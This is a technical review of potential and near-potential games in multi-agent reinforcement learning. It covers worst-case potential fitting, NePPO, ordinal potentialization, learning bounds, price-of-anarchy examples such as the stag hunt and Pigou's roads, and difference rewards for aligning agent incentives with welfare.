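The closed-cycle test determines how small $\alpha$ can be. The changes in $\Phi$ sum to zero around any closed loop, so if the movers' payoff changes sum to $S$ over the loop's $L$ steps, at least one step has an error of at least $|S|/L$. By a standard result about weighted networks, the smallest possible $\alpha$ in a finite game is the largest $|S|/L$ over all loops. The worst loop in this game has four steps and a sum of 6, so the smallest possible $\alpha$ is 1.5.

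Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011), in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, use convex optimisation to find the best-fitting function for a finite game. They measure distance by the largest error because it gives tighter bounds on how players learn than a sum of squares would. Their method can also rescale the players' payoffs during the search. This helps in games like the earlier one with influences of 0.8 and 0.4, where doubling one player's payoff created an exact potential. The scaling factors must be at least 1, since otherwise the optimiser could reduce the error by shrinking everyone's payoffs towards zero. Finding the closest weighted potential game to the original payoffs is harder because the problem isn't convex.

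### A game whose smallest alpha is 2

Chen and Maheshwari test their method on a two-by-two game that Candogan and colleagues also use as an example. Let $x_i$ be the probability that player $i$ chooses its first action. The expected payoffs are

$$u_1=12-4x_1-10x_2+10x_1x_2,\qquad u_2=10-2x_1-8x_2+2x_1x_2,$$

and the candidate function is $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2+\theta_3x_1x_2$. The table follows one loop through the four joint actions, written as $(x_1,x_2)$.

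| Deviation | Mover | Mover's payoff change | Candidate's change | Change in the best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) to (1,0) | Player 1 | −4 | $\theta_1$ | −2 |
| (1,0) to (1,1) | Player 2 | −6 | $\theta_2+\theta_3$ | −4 |
| (1,1) to (0,1) | Player 1 | −6 | $-\theta_1-\theta_3$ | −4 |
| (0,1) to (0,0) | Player 2 | +8 | $-\theta_2$ | +10 |

The payoff changes sum to −8 and the candidate's changes sum to zero, so the four errors add up to 8 and at least one is 2 or more. The largest error is exactly 2 only if every step has an error of 2, which requires $\theta_1=-2$, $\theta_2=-10$ and $\theta_3=6$. Randomising doesn't make the error larger, because when player 1 changes its probability from $x_1$ to $x_1'$, the error is $(x_1'-x_1)(2-4x_2)$, which lies between −2 and 2. The same holds for player 2.

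So the smallest $\alpha$ is 2, but the agents do better than this suggests. The fitted function peaks at (0,0), the original game's only equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only their own action.

In this game, least squares on uniformly sampled strategies gives the same answer as worst-case fitting, (−2, −10, 6), because it spreads the loop's error evenly, as it did in matching pennies. The game is a good check on whether a solver finds a known answer, but it can't show an advantage of worst-case fitting over regression.

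### Searching for the worst deviations

With continuous actions there are infinitely many deviations, and finding the one with the largest error is itself a hard optimisation problem. Chen and Maheshwari study players who know only their own payoffs. They consider functions that are linear in $d$ coefficients, though not necessarily in the actions, with three coefficients for the two-player game.

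For any finite set of deviations, we can ask how small the largest error on that set can be. The answer is a lower bound on the best $\alpha$, because a function that does well everywhere must also do well on the set. The method relies on the fact that some set of $d+1$ deviations gives the best $\alpha$ exactly. In the two-player game, the four steps of the loop are such a set. The computation therefore has two levels:

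1. An outer search proposes a set of $d+1$ deviations, which a coordinator sends to all the players.
2. The players jointly find the coefficients with the smallest worst-case error on that set.
3. The outer search changes the set to make this error as large as possible.

In the second step, each player keeps its own copy of the coefficients and of a proposed error limit $t$. It also keeps a penalty weight, which grows when its worst error on the set exceeds $t$. The player adjusts its coefficients to reduce that error, lowers $t$ when its penalty weight is small, and moves its copies towards those of its neighbours. It never shares its payoff function. The error of this inner solver shrinks roughly as $K^{-1/4}$ after $K$ iterations, so reducing it tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many iterations.

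Chen and Maheshwari try two outer searches. EXOTIC, a tree search, divides the space of deviation sets into ever smaller cells and devotes more computation to the promising ones. It is guaranteed to approach the best $\alpha$, but it needs too much computation when there are many coefficients. The second, a zeroth-order search, needs less computation and estimates a gradient from function values alone. It changes the set slightly in a random direction, checks whether the error rises, and moves accordingly, but it is not guaranteed to find the worst set.

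| Players | Outer search | Largest error of the fitted function | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | EXOTIC | 2.066 | 2 (known optimum) |
| 2 | Zeroth-order | 2.344 | 2 (known optimum) |
| 3 | EXOTIC | 0.3693 | 0.4480 (analytical construction) |
| 50 | Zeroth-order | 31.78 | 33.51 (analytical construction) |

These are the best results among the settings tried. The three-player result is 17.58% better than a function that earlier researchers derived by hand, and the 50-player result is 5.16% better. Four of the nine settings for 50 players beat the hand-derived function. The experimenters used an exact formula for the error over all deviations to choose the best setting and the best point in its run. Most games have no such formula. Without one, a user would have trouble knowing which output to keep, because a set of deviations that gives a better lower bound can still produce worse coefficients.

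The games with 3 and 50 players have payoffs

$$u_i=-\tfrac12a_i^2+a_i+a_i\sum_{j\ne i}V_{ij}a_j,$$

where each action lies between −1 and 1 and the weights $V_{ij}$ are random. The fitted function has one coefficient $r_{ij}$ for each pair, so it has to compromise whenever $V_{ij}$ and $V_{ji}$ differ. If the other coefficients match the payoffs, player $i$'s largest error is $2\sum_j|r_{ij}-V_{ij}|$. The analytical construction sets $r_{ij}$ to the average of $V_{ij}$ and $V_{ji}$, which divides each pair's mismatch equally. But only the player with the largest total error determines $\alpha$. We can lower it by moving each $r_{ij}$ towards the weight of whichever player has the larger total, at the expense of the other.

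This also shows roughly how much improvement was possible with 50 players. The weights are uniform between 0.2 and 1.8, so $V_{ij}$ and $V_{ji}$ differ by about 0.53 on average. A typical player's error under the analytical function is therefore about 26, and the worst-off player's is 33.51. Sharing the mismatches evenly would bring everyone to about 26, an improvement of roughly 22%. The zeroth-order search achieved about a quarter of that improvement, which is reasonable for a search over sets of 1,326 deviations with 100 numbers each. Someone who knew all the weights could find the optimum with an ordinary linear program.

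However, a smaller $\alpha$ would improve the guarantee without changing what the agents do. All the weights are positive, so if everyone else chooses 1, each player's best response is also 1. Everyone choosing 1 is therefore an exact equilibrium, and the analytical function already peaks there.

One can also use a nearby potential game without calculating $\alpha$. *An α-potential linear approximation for LQ differential games* (2026) first solves an exact potential game, then linearises the original game's equilibrium equations around that solution. The potential game is therefore the starting point for a correction rather than the final objective.

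### NePPO: matching incentives only where the agents end up

The proof of the guarantee uses very few deviations. It needs the function to be accurate when a player deviates from the team equilibrium, and says nothing about joint strategies that the agents never reach. NePPO, the method of Kalanther and colleagues, takes advantage of this. Given a candidate $\Phi$, let $\pi^*$ be an equilibrium of the team game with reward $\Phi$, and let $b_i$ be player $i$'s best response to the others' policies in $\pi^*$, judged by its own value $V_i$. The mismatch for player $i$ is

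$$F_i(\Phi)=\big[V_i(b_i,\pi^*_{-i})-V_i(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\Phi(\pi^*)-\Phi(b_i,\pi^*_{-i})\big].$$

The first bracket is what the player would gain by deviating, and the second is what the team would lose. Neither can be negative. If every mismatch is at most $\alpha$, no player can gain more than $\alpha$ by deviating. This makes $\pi^*$ an $\alpha$-approximate equilibrium, which is the paper's main theorem.

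A small mismatch therefore guarantees that $\pi^*$ is an approximate equilibrium, but it provides little information about $\Phi$. Multiplying $\Phi$ by 0.001 does not change the team equilibrium, yet it almost eliminates the second bracket. With enough freedom to choose $\Phi$, minimising the mismatch amounts to searching for a joint policy where no agent can gain by changing its own policy. Kalanther and colleagues note that the mismatch can be zero even in a game with no exact potential.

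The training procedure has several loops inside one another. Let $w$ be the parameters of $\Phi$. Each outer iteration goes as follows:

1. Pick a random direction and create two versions of $\Phi$, one with $w$ moved slightly forwards and one with it moved slightly backwards.
2. For each version, train all the agents as a team with $\Phi$ as their common reward.
3. For each version and each agent, train a best response to the other agents on the agent's own reward.
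4. Play out episodes to estimate the values in $F_i$, and combine the players' mismatches with a smooth approximation of the maximum.
5. Move $w$ towards whichever version has the smaller combined mismatch, in proportion to the difference.

With six agents, every iteration runs the team solver twice and the best-response solver 12 times. To save time, each solver continues from its previous policies and may make only a few updates. This can make the measured mismatch too low, because the best-response solver may miss a profitable deviation.

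A small example from the paper shows the search at work. It uses the two-by-two games from the previous section with $k=0$, where the payoffs are:

| | $B_1$ | $B_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $A_1$ | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 |
| $A_2$ | 0.5, 1.75 | 0, 2 |

The candidate is a weighted average of the two rewards, with weight $w$ on player 1's. With equal weights it peaks at $(A_2,B_1)$, where its value is 1.125. There player 1 could gain 0.5 by switching to $A_1$, and the team would lose 0.125, so the mismatch is 0.625. Once $w$ exceeds 0.6, the peak moves to $(A_1,B_1)$, the true equilibrium, and the mismatch drops to zero. In the run shown in the paper, $w$ settled at about 0.75. (The paper also counts $w=1$ as a solution. But the team is then indifferent between $B_1$ and $B_2$, and if it chooses $B_2$, player 2 can gain 0.5.)

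A weighted average doesn't work for matching pennies, at $k=1$. The two rewards are exact opposites, so any unequal weighting makes both players pursue one player's goal, and equal weights make the team reward zero everywhere. For the full comparison, Kalanther and colleagues switch to

$$\Phi(x,y)=-(x-p)^2-(y-q)^2,$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the players' probabilities of choosing their second actions, and NePPO adjusts $p$ and $q$. This function can put its peak at any pair of strategies. The team game is then trivial, since its solution is always $(p,q)$, and NePPO is searching directly for an equilibrium. The test shows that the search works, but the fitted function has no meaning as a team objective. It never even uses the players' rewards.

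The table compares NePPO's maximum regret (the most either player could gain) with the IPPO results from the previous section and with results for MAPPO, which trains on the sum of the rewards. The last column gives the calculated regret that remains when $p$ and $q$ minimise the larger mismatch, assuming the best-response solver returns a definite action.

| $k$ | NePPO | IPPO | MAPPO | Regret at the smallest mismatch |
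|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.036 | Did not converge | 1.1 | 0.034 |
| 0.6 | 0.052 | Did not converge | 1.4 | 0.044 |
| 0.8 | 0.034 | Did not converge | 1.7 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.011 | Not applicable | 0 |

NePPO does well throughout, and its remaining regret is close to the calculated value, so most of that regret seems to come from the objective rather than from incomplete training. When $k=0.4$, player 1 chooses its second action 43% of the time at the equilibrium, and player 2 chooses its second action 85% of the time. Very near this point, each player's best response is a single action, far from the current mixture, so the quadratic adds a large penalty. The larger mismatch is at least 0.19 there but only 0.058 at about 24% and 85%, so NePPO settles on the second point even though player 2 could gain 0.034 by changing its strategy.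 Making the quadratic much flatter should largely fix this, because the penalty would shrink while the peak stayed in the same place.

MAPPO's high regret is expected, since it isn't designed to find an equilibrium. IPPO is the more relevant baseline. The paper plots 500 iterations of NePPO against 5,000 of IPPO, but each NePPO iteration contains several training runs, so we can't use the iteration counts to compare how much compute the methods need.

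The larger test is Simple World Comm, the food-gathering and tagging world from the previous section, with six agents. One pursuer can see all the agents it is chasing and sends messages to the other pursuers. The potential is again a weighted average of the agents' rewards, but a small neural network now computes the weights from the state.

NePPO reached a maximum regret of 11.14, compared with 23.90 for IPPO and 51.78 for MAPPO. Kalanther and colleagues couldn't get MADDPG to converge stably. NePPO's regret is roughly half of IPPO's but still well above zero, so it didn't find an equilibrium. These results are better evidence for a fitted common reward than the matrix games are, because here the reward is built from the agents' own objectives. But the paper gives a single figure for each method, without the variation between training runs, and the true regrets could be higher because the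 best responses were themselves learned.

Kalanther and colleagues list three limitations. They have no proof that the training procedure converges. Their gradient estimator uses many samples, and computing gradients directly could be more efficient. They also have no principled way to choose the form of $\Phi$, which affects both performance and which equilibrium the agents reach. The switch from weighted averages to a quadratic and back again shows how much this choice matters.

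### Preserving the direction of incentives

The algorithm in *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* settles for an ordinal potential, which ignores the size of payoff changes. It turns any finite game into one that has such a potential, in these steps:

1. Draw an arrow for every deviation that doesn't lower the mover's payoff, and label it with the gain.
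2. Find groups of joint strategies that players can circulate among by following arrows, and give all the members of a group the same value.
3. Start at zero for any group with no incoming arrows. Then work forwards, giving each group the highest total of an earlier group's value and the gain on an arrow leading from it.
4. Pay every player the resulting value.

In the game with ten actions, the function is 0 when player 1 chooses A and player 2 chooses any action other than its first. Player 1 gains 2 by switching to B, so the function rises to 2. Player 2 then gains 1 by moving to its first action, which raises the function to 3, and player 1 gains 4 by switching back to A, which raises it to 7. The function therefore peaks at the true equilibrium, which least squares missed. Every change in the function has the same sign as the player's gain, but some of the sizes are badly off. If player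 1 already chooses A, player 2 gains 1 by moving to its first action, while the function rises by 7.

Unlike least squares in that game, the method never makes an agent prefer an action that is worse for it, but it can make an agent indifferent between actions that give it different rewards. In matching pennies, all four joint strategies belong to one cycle, so the common reward is constant. In another example from the paper, player 1 gets $h>1$ at one joint strategy, 1 at another and 0 elsewhere. The common reward is again constant, at zero, so the agents may stop at any joint strategy.

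According to the paper, the loss in total expected reward compared with equilibrium is $(h-1)/(2+2h)$. This is always below one half, so the paper's claim that it "can be arbitrarily large" is wrong. However, an agent's incentive to deviate can grow without limit, since player 1 may be stuck at a joint strategy where switching would earn it $h$.

To test the effect on learning, the experimenters generated 1,000 random two-player games with ten actions each, and 1,000 three-player games with four actions each. They simulated learning with replicator dynamics, starting from random strategies.

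| | Two players, ten actions | Three players, four actions |
|---|---|---|
| Converged with the new rewards | 96.6% | 90.6% |
| Converged with the original rewards | 8.6% | 11.8% |
| Final average reward after training on the new rewards | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Final average reward after training on the original rewards | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The average rewards come from the original games, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so purely random play would earn about 0.5. Learning became much faster, and the average reward fell by only a few percent. But the convergence rates make the difference look somewhat larger than it is, because the simulation of each original game stopped as soon as its modified version had converged, and some of the original games might have converged later.

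The results also don't include regret. Convergence here means that agents have stopped changing under the new rewards, but they might still have an incentive to deviate under their original ones. The paper suggests using the new rewards for the first part of training and then restoring the originals, which would expose any such incentive. Like the other methods for finite games, this one needs the full payoff table, so the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of players.

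### Learning from one's own reward near a potential game

So far the agents have trained on the fitted function. If they keep their own rewards instead, a nearby potential game still tells us something about where they will go, but the guarantees are weaker. Small changes in payoffs can have large effects on learning, as a game from Candogan and colleagues illustrates:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
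|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: B | 1, 0 | −0.01, 2 |

Suppose the players take turns making any switch that raises their own payoff. From AA, player 1 moves to B and gains 1, player 2 moves to B and gains 2, player 1 goes back to A and gains 0.01, and player 2 goes back to A and gains 1. They repeat this forever. If we change −0.01 to 0.01, player 1 has no reason to leave BB and play stops there.

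A fitted common reward clearly helps in this case. The loop's sum is 4.01, so the closest potential function has an $\alpha$ of about 1. This function peaks at BB, and agents that train on it will stay there, although player 1 could gain 0.01 by moving. Agents that follow their own rewards keep returning to a position where player 2 can gain 2.

Candogan and colleagues prove a general bound for this kind of learning. If the closest potential game is at distance $\delta$ (the smallest $\alpha$) and there are $h$ joint strategies, the players eventually stay among joint strategies where nobody can gain more than $\delta h$. The proof again uses the closed-cycle test. If the players keep cycling, their gains around a cycle add up to at most $\delta$ per step, and a cycle has at most $h$ steps, so the total is at most $\delta h$. Every step is an improvement, so no single gain can exceed that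 total.

The bound is informative only for small games. Eight agents with five actions each have 390,625 joint strategies, so even a $\delta$ of 0.001 allows gains of about 390. At an equilibrium of the fitted team game, the limit on gains isn't multiplied by the number of joint strategies, so it would be 0.001. This is probably the best theoretical reason to train agents on a fitted function instead of their own rewards. It assumes that someone can find a function with that $\alpha$ and that the agents reach an equilibrium of the team game.

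The second learning rule is logit response. At each step, one randomly chosen player picks an action, with higher probabilities for actions with higher payoffs, and a parameter $\tau$ controls how often the player picks an action other than the best one. In an exact potential game, as $\tau$ approaches zero, the players spend almost all their time where the potential is highest. So they can find the highest peak without anyone fitting the function, though the result doesn't limit how long this takes. In a near-potential game, the strategies they favour have a potential within $4\delta(h-1)$ of the maximum. The factor $h$ makes this bound just as loose in large games.

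The results are better for fictitious play, in which each player best responds to the frequencies of the others' past actions. After enough updates, each further update raises the potential as long as some player could gain more than $M\delta$ by deviating from the current frequencies, where $M$ is the number of players. For eight agents and a $\delta$ of 0.001, that threshold is 0.008. The frequencies can leave the set of $M\delta$-approximate equilibria after entering it, but their potential won't stay below the lowest value in that set. Candogan and colleagues acknowledge that this description may be loose when a game has several equilibria. If there are finitely many equilibria and $\delta$ is small enough, the frequencies end up close to one of them. How small $\delta$ must be depends on the payoffs.

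For stochastic games, Etesami's learning rates also have no factor of $h$, but they include error terms for the effect of each agent's action on the next state.

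## Is the potential an objective worth maximising?

"Aligned" can mean that a single function rises whenever any agent improves its own reward, or that raising that function is good for the agents or whoever deploys them. A potential guarantees only the first. In the prisoner's dilemma, the potential is highest at mutual defection, where the players' total payoff is 2, the lowest in the game.

The dummy terms explain the difference. Adding up the payoffs of $N$ players gives

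$$\sum_i u_i(a)=N\Phi(a)+\sum_i d_i(a_{-i}).$$

The potential leaves out the second sum, so two games with the same potential can rank the same outcomes in opposite orders.

### The stag hunt

In the coordination games from earlier sections, the potential was highest at the best outcome because the players had identical payoffs. A stag hunt also has two equilibria, but its potential is higher at the one that is worse for both players. Two hunters each choose stag or hare. A hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other does. Two stag hunters get 4 each, and a lone stag hunter gets 0.

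| Joint strategy | Payoffs | Potential | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt hare | 3, 3 | 0 | 6 |
| One stag, one hare | 0 and 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Both hunt stag | 4, 4 | −2 | 8 |

A hunter who switches alone from hare-hare loses 3, and one who switches alone from stag-stag loses 1. The gap of 2 between the potential's peaks is the difference between these losses, so the potential measures how much a hunter loses by deviating from each equilibrium and doesn't reflect how much the hunters earn there. If each hunter also received 100 whenever the other hunted stag, each would earn 104 at stag-stag, but the potential wouldn't change.

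A better optimiser makes things worse in this game. Hunters who start at stag-stag and follow their own rewards stay there, while a planner that searches the whole potential moves them to hare-hare. Logit response with very little noise does the same. (Gradient learners usually end up at hare-hare too. Hunting stag pays only if the other hunter does so more than three quarters of the time, so from uniformly random starting probabilities they reach stag-stag in one case in eight.)

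### Pigou's two roads

The third example, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, has a very large number of drivers and two roads. One road always takes an hour. The other takes $x$ hours if a fraction $x$ of the drivers use it. Since drivers want short journeys, the potential is now something they descend:

$$\Phi(x)=\int_0^x t\,dt+(1-x)=\tfrac12x^2+1-x.$$

The potential has slope $x-1$, so it falls until everyone is on the second road, when every journey takes an hour. The average journey time is $x^2+1-x$ hours, which is lowest at $x=\tfrac12$. Half the drivers then take an hour and half take 30 minutes, for an average of 45 minutes.

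The two formulas differ only in the factor of one half on $x^2$. A driver who joins the second road adds $x$ to the average through their own journey time and another $x$ by slowing everyone else down. The potential includes only the first effect.

### How bad can an equilibrium be?

The price of anarchy compares the worst equilibrium with the best possible outcome, and the price of stability compares the best equilibrium with that same outcome. Both ratios are at least 1 for costs, while for rewards researchers often define them so that they are at most 1.

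| Game | Price of anarchy | Price of stability | At the potential's optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (rewards) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Stag hunt (rewards) | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Pigou's roads (costs) | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |

Potential arguments mostly bound the price of stability. Suppose the potential $\Phi$ always lies between $C/2$ and $C$, where $C$ is the total cost, as it does when the time on each road is either constant or proportional to its traffic. If $x$ minimises the potential and $x^*$ is the social optimum, then $C(x) \le 2\Phi(x) \le 2\Phi(x^*) \le 2C(x^*)$. Since $x$ is an equilibrium, the price of stability is at most 2.

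*On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games* (2008) uses a more careful argument to get a bound of $4/((3-\epsilon)(1+\epsilon))$ when drivers tolerate a route that takes up to $1+\epsilon$ times as long as their best alternative. With $\epsilon=0$ this is 4/3, which Pigou's roads attain. With $\epsilon=0.2$ it is about 1.19, so some tolerance for slower routes makes a better outcome possible. These figures assume that travel time is linear in traffic. If the second road took $x^{10}$ hours, total travel time at equilibrium would be about 3.5 times the optimum.

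The bound also applies to the price of anarchy when every equilibrium is a global optimum of the potential. Otherwise it may not, because agents can stop at a worse local optimum. Every equilibrium is a global optimum when there are very many drivers, each a small part of the traffic. *Tight Inefficiency Bounds for Perception-Parameterized Affine Congestion Games* (2017) notes that the same is true for finitely many drivers with the same origin and destination on a class of simple networks. More generally, *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (2024) describes potential minimisers as usually a good approximation to the social optimum. A fitted potential is therefore a fairly safe objective for routing, particularly in networks chosen for their efficient equilibria, like those in the SPot-AC tests. The stag hunt with the extra 100 shows that it isn't safe in every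 game.

*Asymmetric Network Games* (Rokade, Jain and colleagues, 2025) bounds the welfare loss for players who choose numbers and benefit from one another's choices. Take two players with payoffs $-\tfrac12a_i^2+a_i+0.2\,a_1a_2$. The potential includes the interaction term once but the total payoff includes it twice, so each player chooses 1.25 at equilibrium, below the roughly 1.67 that maximises the total. The total payoff is only 7% higher at the optimum than at equilibrium, whereas the sharpest of the paper's three bounds allows a factor of 5.6 and the simplest allows about 146.

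### Choosing the welfare function first

If someone can set the agents' rewards, they can start from the outcome they want. Let $G(a)$ be the welfare function, for example the total payoff, and give each agent the reward

$$g_i(a)=G(a)-f_i(a_{-i}),$$

where $f_i$ can be any function of the others' actions. When agent $i$ alone changes its action, $f_i$ stays fixed, so $g_i$ changes by exactly as much as $G$. The welfare function is now an exact potential, and there's no need to fit one. This is the earlier split into a potential and a dummy term, used in reverse.

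Wolpert and Tumer call these rewards difference utilities in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*. One choice of $f_i$ is the welfare that would result if agent $i$ took a fixed default action instead. The agent's reward is then the difference in welfare between its actual action and the default.

In the prisoner's dilemma, let $G$ be the total payoff and let defection be the default. A player who cooperates gets $4-3=1$ if the other player cooperates and $3-2=1$ if the other defects. A player who defects always gets 0. Cooperation is now better whatever the other player does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

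A charge on defection has the same effect. Defecting gains a player 1 and reduces the other player's payoff by 2, so a charge of 2 leaves the defector 1 worse off. On Pigou's roads, the corresponding charge is a toll of $x$, the delay that one more driver causes everyone else. Delay plus toll on the second road is then $2x$, and the road's contribution to the potential rises from $x^2/2$ to $x^2$. That makes the potential equal to the average journey time, so half the drivers take each road.

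When agents affect each other symmetrically, doubling the interaction term in each agent's reward is enough to make the correction, because each agent's effect on another equals the part of the interaction already in its own reward. In the two-player example above, raising 0.2 to 0.4 in both payoffs makes the sum of the original payoffs a potential for the new game.

The same correction applies to recent work on self-driving cars. *Markov Potential Game Construction and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds rewards from terms for each vehicle's own driving and symmetric terms for pairs of vehicles. As in the navigation game, the potential counts each pair once, provided each vehicle's next state depends only on its own state and action. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests speed tracking as an example of the first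 kind of term and collision penalties as an example of the second. To make the potential equal the vehicles' original total reward, a designer would double every vehicle's collision penalty.

### What a designed reward leaves unsolved

Making welfare the potential guarantees that the best outcome is an equilibrium, so the price of stability becomes 1, but it doesn't remove the other equilibria. In the stag hunt, a hunter given a difference reward still loses 3 by switching to stag while the other hunts hare. Hare-hare does become easier to avoid, because hunting stag is now the better choice when the other hunter does so more than three eighths of the time. Gradient learners with random starting points reach stag-stag in about 72% of cases instead of 12.5%.

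Wolpert and Tumer argue that a tragedy of the commons is impossible when every agent's reward moves in the same direction as welfare. That is right if a tragedy means agents gaining at the group's expense. But two hunters stuck hunting hare would both be better off if they both hunted stag, and Wolpert and Tumer acknowledge that such systems may settle at a local maximum.

A further difficulty is that the subtracted term may not cancel when agents react to one another's earlier actions, for the same reason that the equivalence theorem fails. Wolpert and Tumer therefore replace everything the agent's action influences, at every later step, with fixed values before computing the subtracted term. This requires knowing who influences whom. Their own experiments used an approximation in which agents don't affect one another's actions.

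### Sixty agents and seven nights

Rewarding every agent with $G$ itself also counts as a difference reward, with $f_i=0$. Like a shared potential, it gives each agent in a large group a weak signal. Wolpert and Tumer compare this with stock options, which motivate employees better in small companies than in large ones. Subtracting a well-chosen $f_i$ removes much of the variation that other agents cause, without changing the incentive.

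*Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* tests this with 60 agents choosing which nights to attend a bar. In the simplest version, each agent picks one of seven nights, and a night with $y$ visitors contributes $y\,e^{-y/3}$ to welfare. The shared reward did poorly in all six versions, which differed in how many nights each agent attended. A difference reward whose default was the average action did well in all six. With absence as the default, an agent needs to know only the attendance on its own night, whereas the shared reward requires the attendance on all seven.

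The example also shows that maximising a total can leave most visitors with practically nothing. If we read $e^{-y/3}$ as each visitor's enjoyment, agents who follow their own enjoyment spread out evenly, with eight or nine on each night. Each gets 0.05 to 0.07, and the total is about 3.5. The highest possible total is about 6.6, with three visitors on each of six nights and the other 42 all on the seventh. This allocation is an equilibrium under difference rewards, because an agent that moved from the crowded night to a quiet one would lower the total by about 0.05.

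Proportional fairness instead measures welfare by the sum of the logarithms of everyone's enjoyment. Maximising this sum means minimising the sum of the squared attendances, which the even split does. So agents who follow their own interests in this game already maximise one reasonable measure of welfare, while getting about half the maximum on another.

### Protecting the worst case or the best

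Making welfare the potential isn't always the best way to protect against bad equilibria. *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2023) compares three rewards for agents that move around a grid and cover valuable squares. Welfare is the total value covered, and covering a square twice adds nothing. If every agent receives the total, or its own marginal contribution to it, every equilibrium achieves at least half the optimal welfare. Giving each agent a share of the value of its squares, with smaller shares where more agents overlap, raises the guarantee to $1-1/e$, or about 63%.

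The sharing rule pays an agent 1 for covering a square of value 1 alone, and pays two agents about 0.42 each for covering it together. Suppose sensor 1 can cover X, worth 1, or Y, worth 0.9, and sensor 2 can cover X or Z, worth 0.1. If each sensor is paid its marginal contribution, they can get stuck at X and Z, with a total of 1.1, because sensor 2 would earn nothing by joining sensor 1 at X. Under the sharing rule, sensor 2 joins sensor 1 at X, sensor 1 then moves to Y, and the total rises to 1.9.

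But the same rule can lead agents away from the best outcome. If sensor 1 can cover only X, and Z is worth 0.3, sensor 2 earns more by duplicating X than by covering Z. The total value covered is then 1, whereas rewarding marginal contributions would have given 1.3. *Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems* (2017) studies this trade-off between the price of anarchy and the price of stability, and finds that giving agents extra information about the whole system can avoid it.

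In the test by Zhang and colleagues, three agents moved around a seven-by-seven grid for ten steps. All three reward rules led to a welfare of about 50, compared with roughly 70 at the optimum, so the choice of rule had no clear effect there, even though the rules have different guarantees. The theory also requires each agent to control and see only its own position. Without the paper's extra condition on each round's rewards, a guarantee that holds in every round may not hold for the whole game. In one small game, every round has a price of anarchy of at least 1/2, but the whole game has a price of anarchy of 7/16.

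### Designed objectives in multi-agent learning

Engineers have used designed potentials for some time. *Cooperative Control and Potential Games* (Marden, Arslan and Shamma, 2009) shows how to express tasks such as consensus and coverage by moving sensors as potential games or weakly acyclic games. In a weakly acyclic game, some sequence of individual improvements leads to an equilibrium from any starting point. For consensus, each robot could lose reward in proportion to its distance from its neighbours. The negative sum of those distances, counting each pair once, is then a potential, and it is highest when the robots meet. The paper also extends existing learning rules to agents with restricted moves, such as a robot that can reach only nearby positions, and to objectives that change over time.

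Newer work often starts with agents that have their own interests and mixes in a collective objective. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) ask in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* how much weight the collective objective needs before mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. If an agent's reward is $(1-\alpha)$ times its own payoff plus $\alpha$ times the total, defecting in the prisoner's dilemma changes that reward by $(1-\alpha)-\alpha$, so $\alpha$ must be at least one half for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium.

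For the stag hunt, the required weight is zero because stag-stag is already an equilibrium. This result concerns only the best equilibrium, so the agents could still settle on hare-hare.

Xu and colleagues prefer proportional fairness to the total and replace payoffs with their logarithms. One drawback is that the required weight then depends on where the payoff scale starts. If we add 1 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma to make them all positive, an agent needs a weight of about 0.26 on the other player's log-payoff. If we add 10 instead, it needs 0.44, even though the players' gains and losses are the same.

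Their main experiment uses CleanUp, a simulated world where seven agents pick apples but the apples grow only if someone cleans the river. Agents trained on the sum of rewards collected about 40 apples per episode, and only two of them learned to harvest. Agents trained on proportional fairness collected about 120, divided fairly evenly. Since 120 apples were possible, the first group had failed at its own objective, so this result isn't evidence that the sum is the wrong objective. Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to the weak link between an agent's actions and a reward that depends on everybody. Difference rewards address this problem, so a comparison with them would have been informative.

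Weak signals may also explain why partial altruism did best. With one of the fair algorithms, agents that put a weight of 0.7 on the other agents collected the most apples, and fully cooperative agents collected the fewest. The method has no convergence proof, and the experiments cover one environment.

Other methods change the learning updates instead of the rewards. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) defines a conflict as a point where an agent's own gradient and the gradient of the group's average return have a negative inner product. In the stag hunt, this happens when the other hunter chooses stag with probability between 3/8 and 3/4. The paper also describes an earlier method, Altruistic Gradient Adjustment, which pulls agents towards stable points of the collective objective and pushes them away from unstable ones. These agents no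 longer follow only their own rewards, so someone has to control their learning algorithm.

A social reward doesn't always change the equilibrium. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima* (2025) checks all 1,024 joint choices in a two-route network with ten vehicles and finds a single equilibrium, where every vehicle takes the same route. This equilibrium also has the shortest total travel time, and adding a social term to the rewards does not change it. Any benefit of the social term in that network must come from making the equilibrium easier to learn.

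### Who sets the rewards?

A company that trains its own robots can write their reward functions, so it has little reason to maximise a potential fitted to some earlier set of rewards. SPot-AC's standard version already pools the agents' rewards during training. Adding them up would give the total payoff directly, with no fitting step. (NePPO's designer can favour some equilibria through the form of the fitted function, but that is an indirect way to express a preference about welfare.)

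A fitted potential makes more sense as an objective when agents will keep following their own interests after training. Agents trained to maximise their total reward in the prisoner's dilemma will cooperate, but either could gain 1 by defecting if its owner restored its original reward. In a one-shot game, no agent can gain by deviating alone from an equilibrium found with an accurate potential. The potential is useful for predicting which outcomes self-interested agents can settle on, and for checking whether a proposed rule change would lead them to a better one.

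Changing the rules requires information that the potential leaves out. To set the right charge in the prisoner's dilemma, someone must know that defection lowers the other player's payoff by 2, and this number appears only in the dummy term. The observer also needs a welfare function, and the bar example shows how much depends on that choice.

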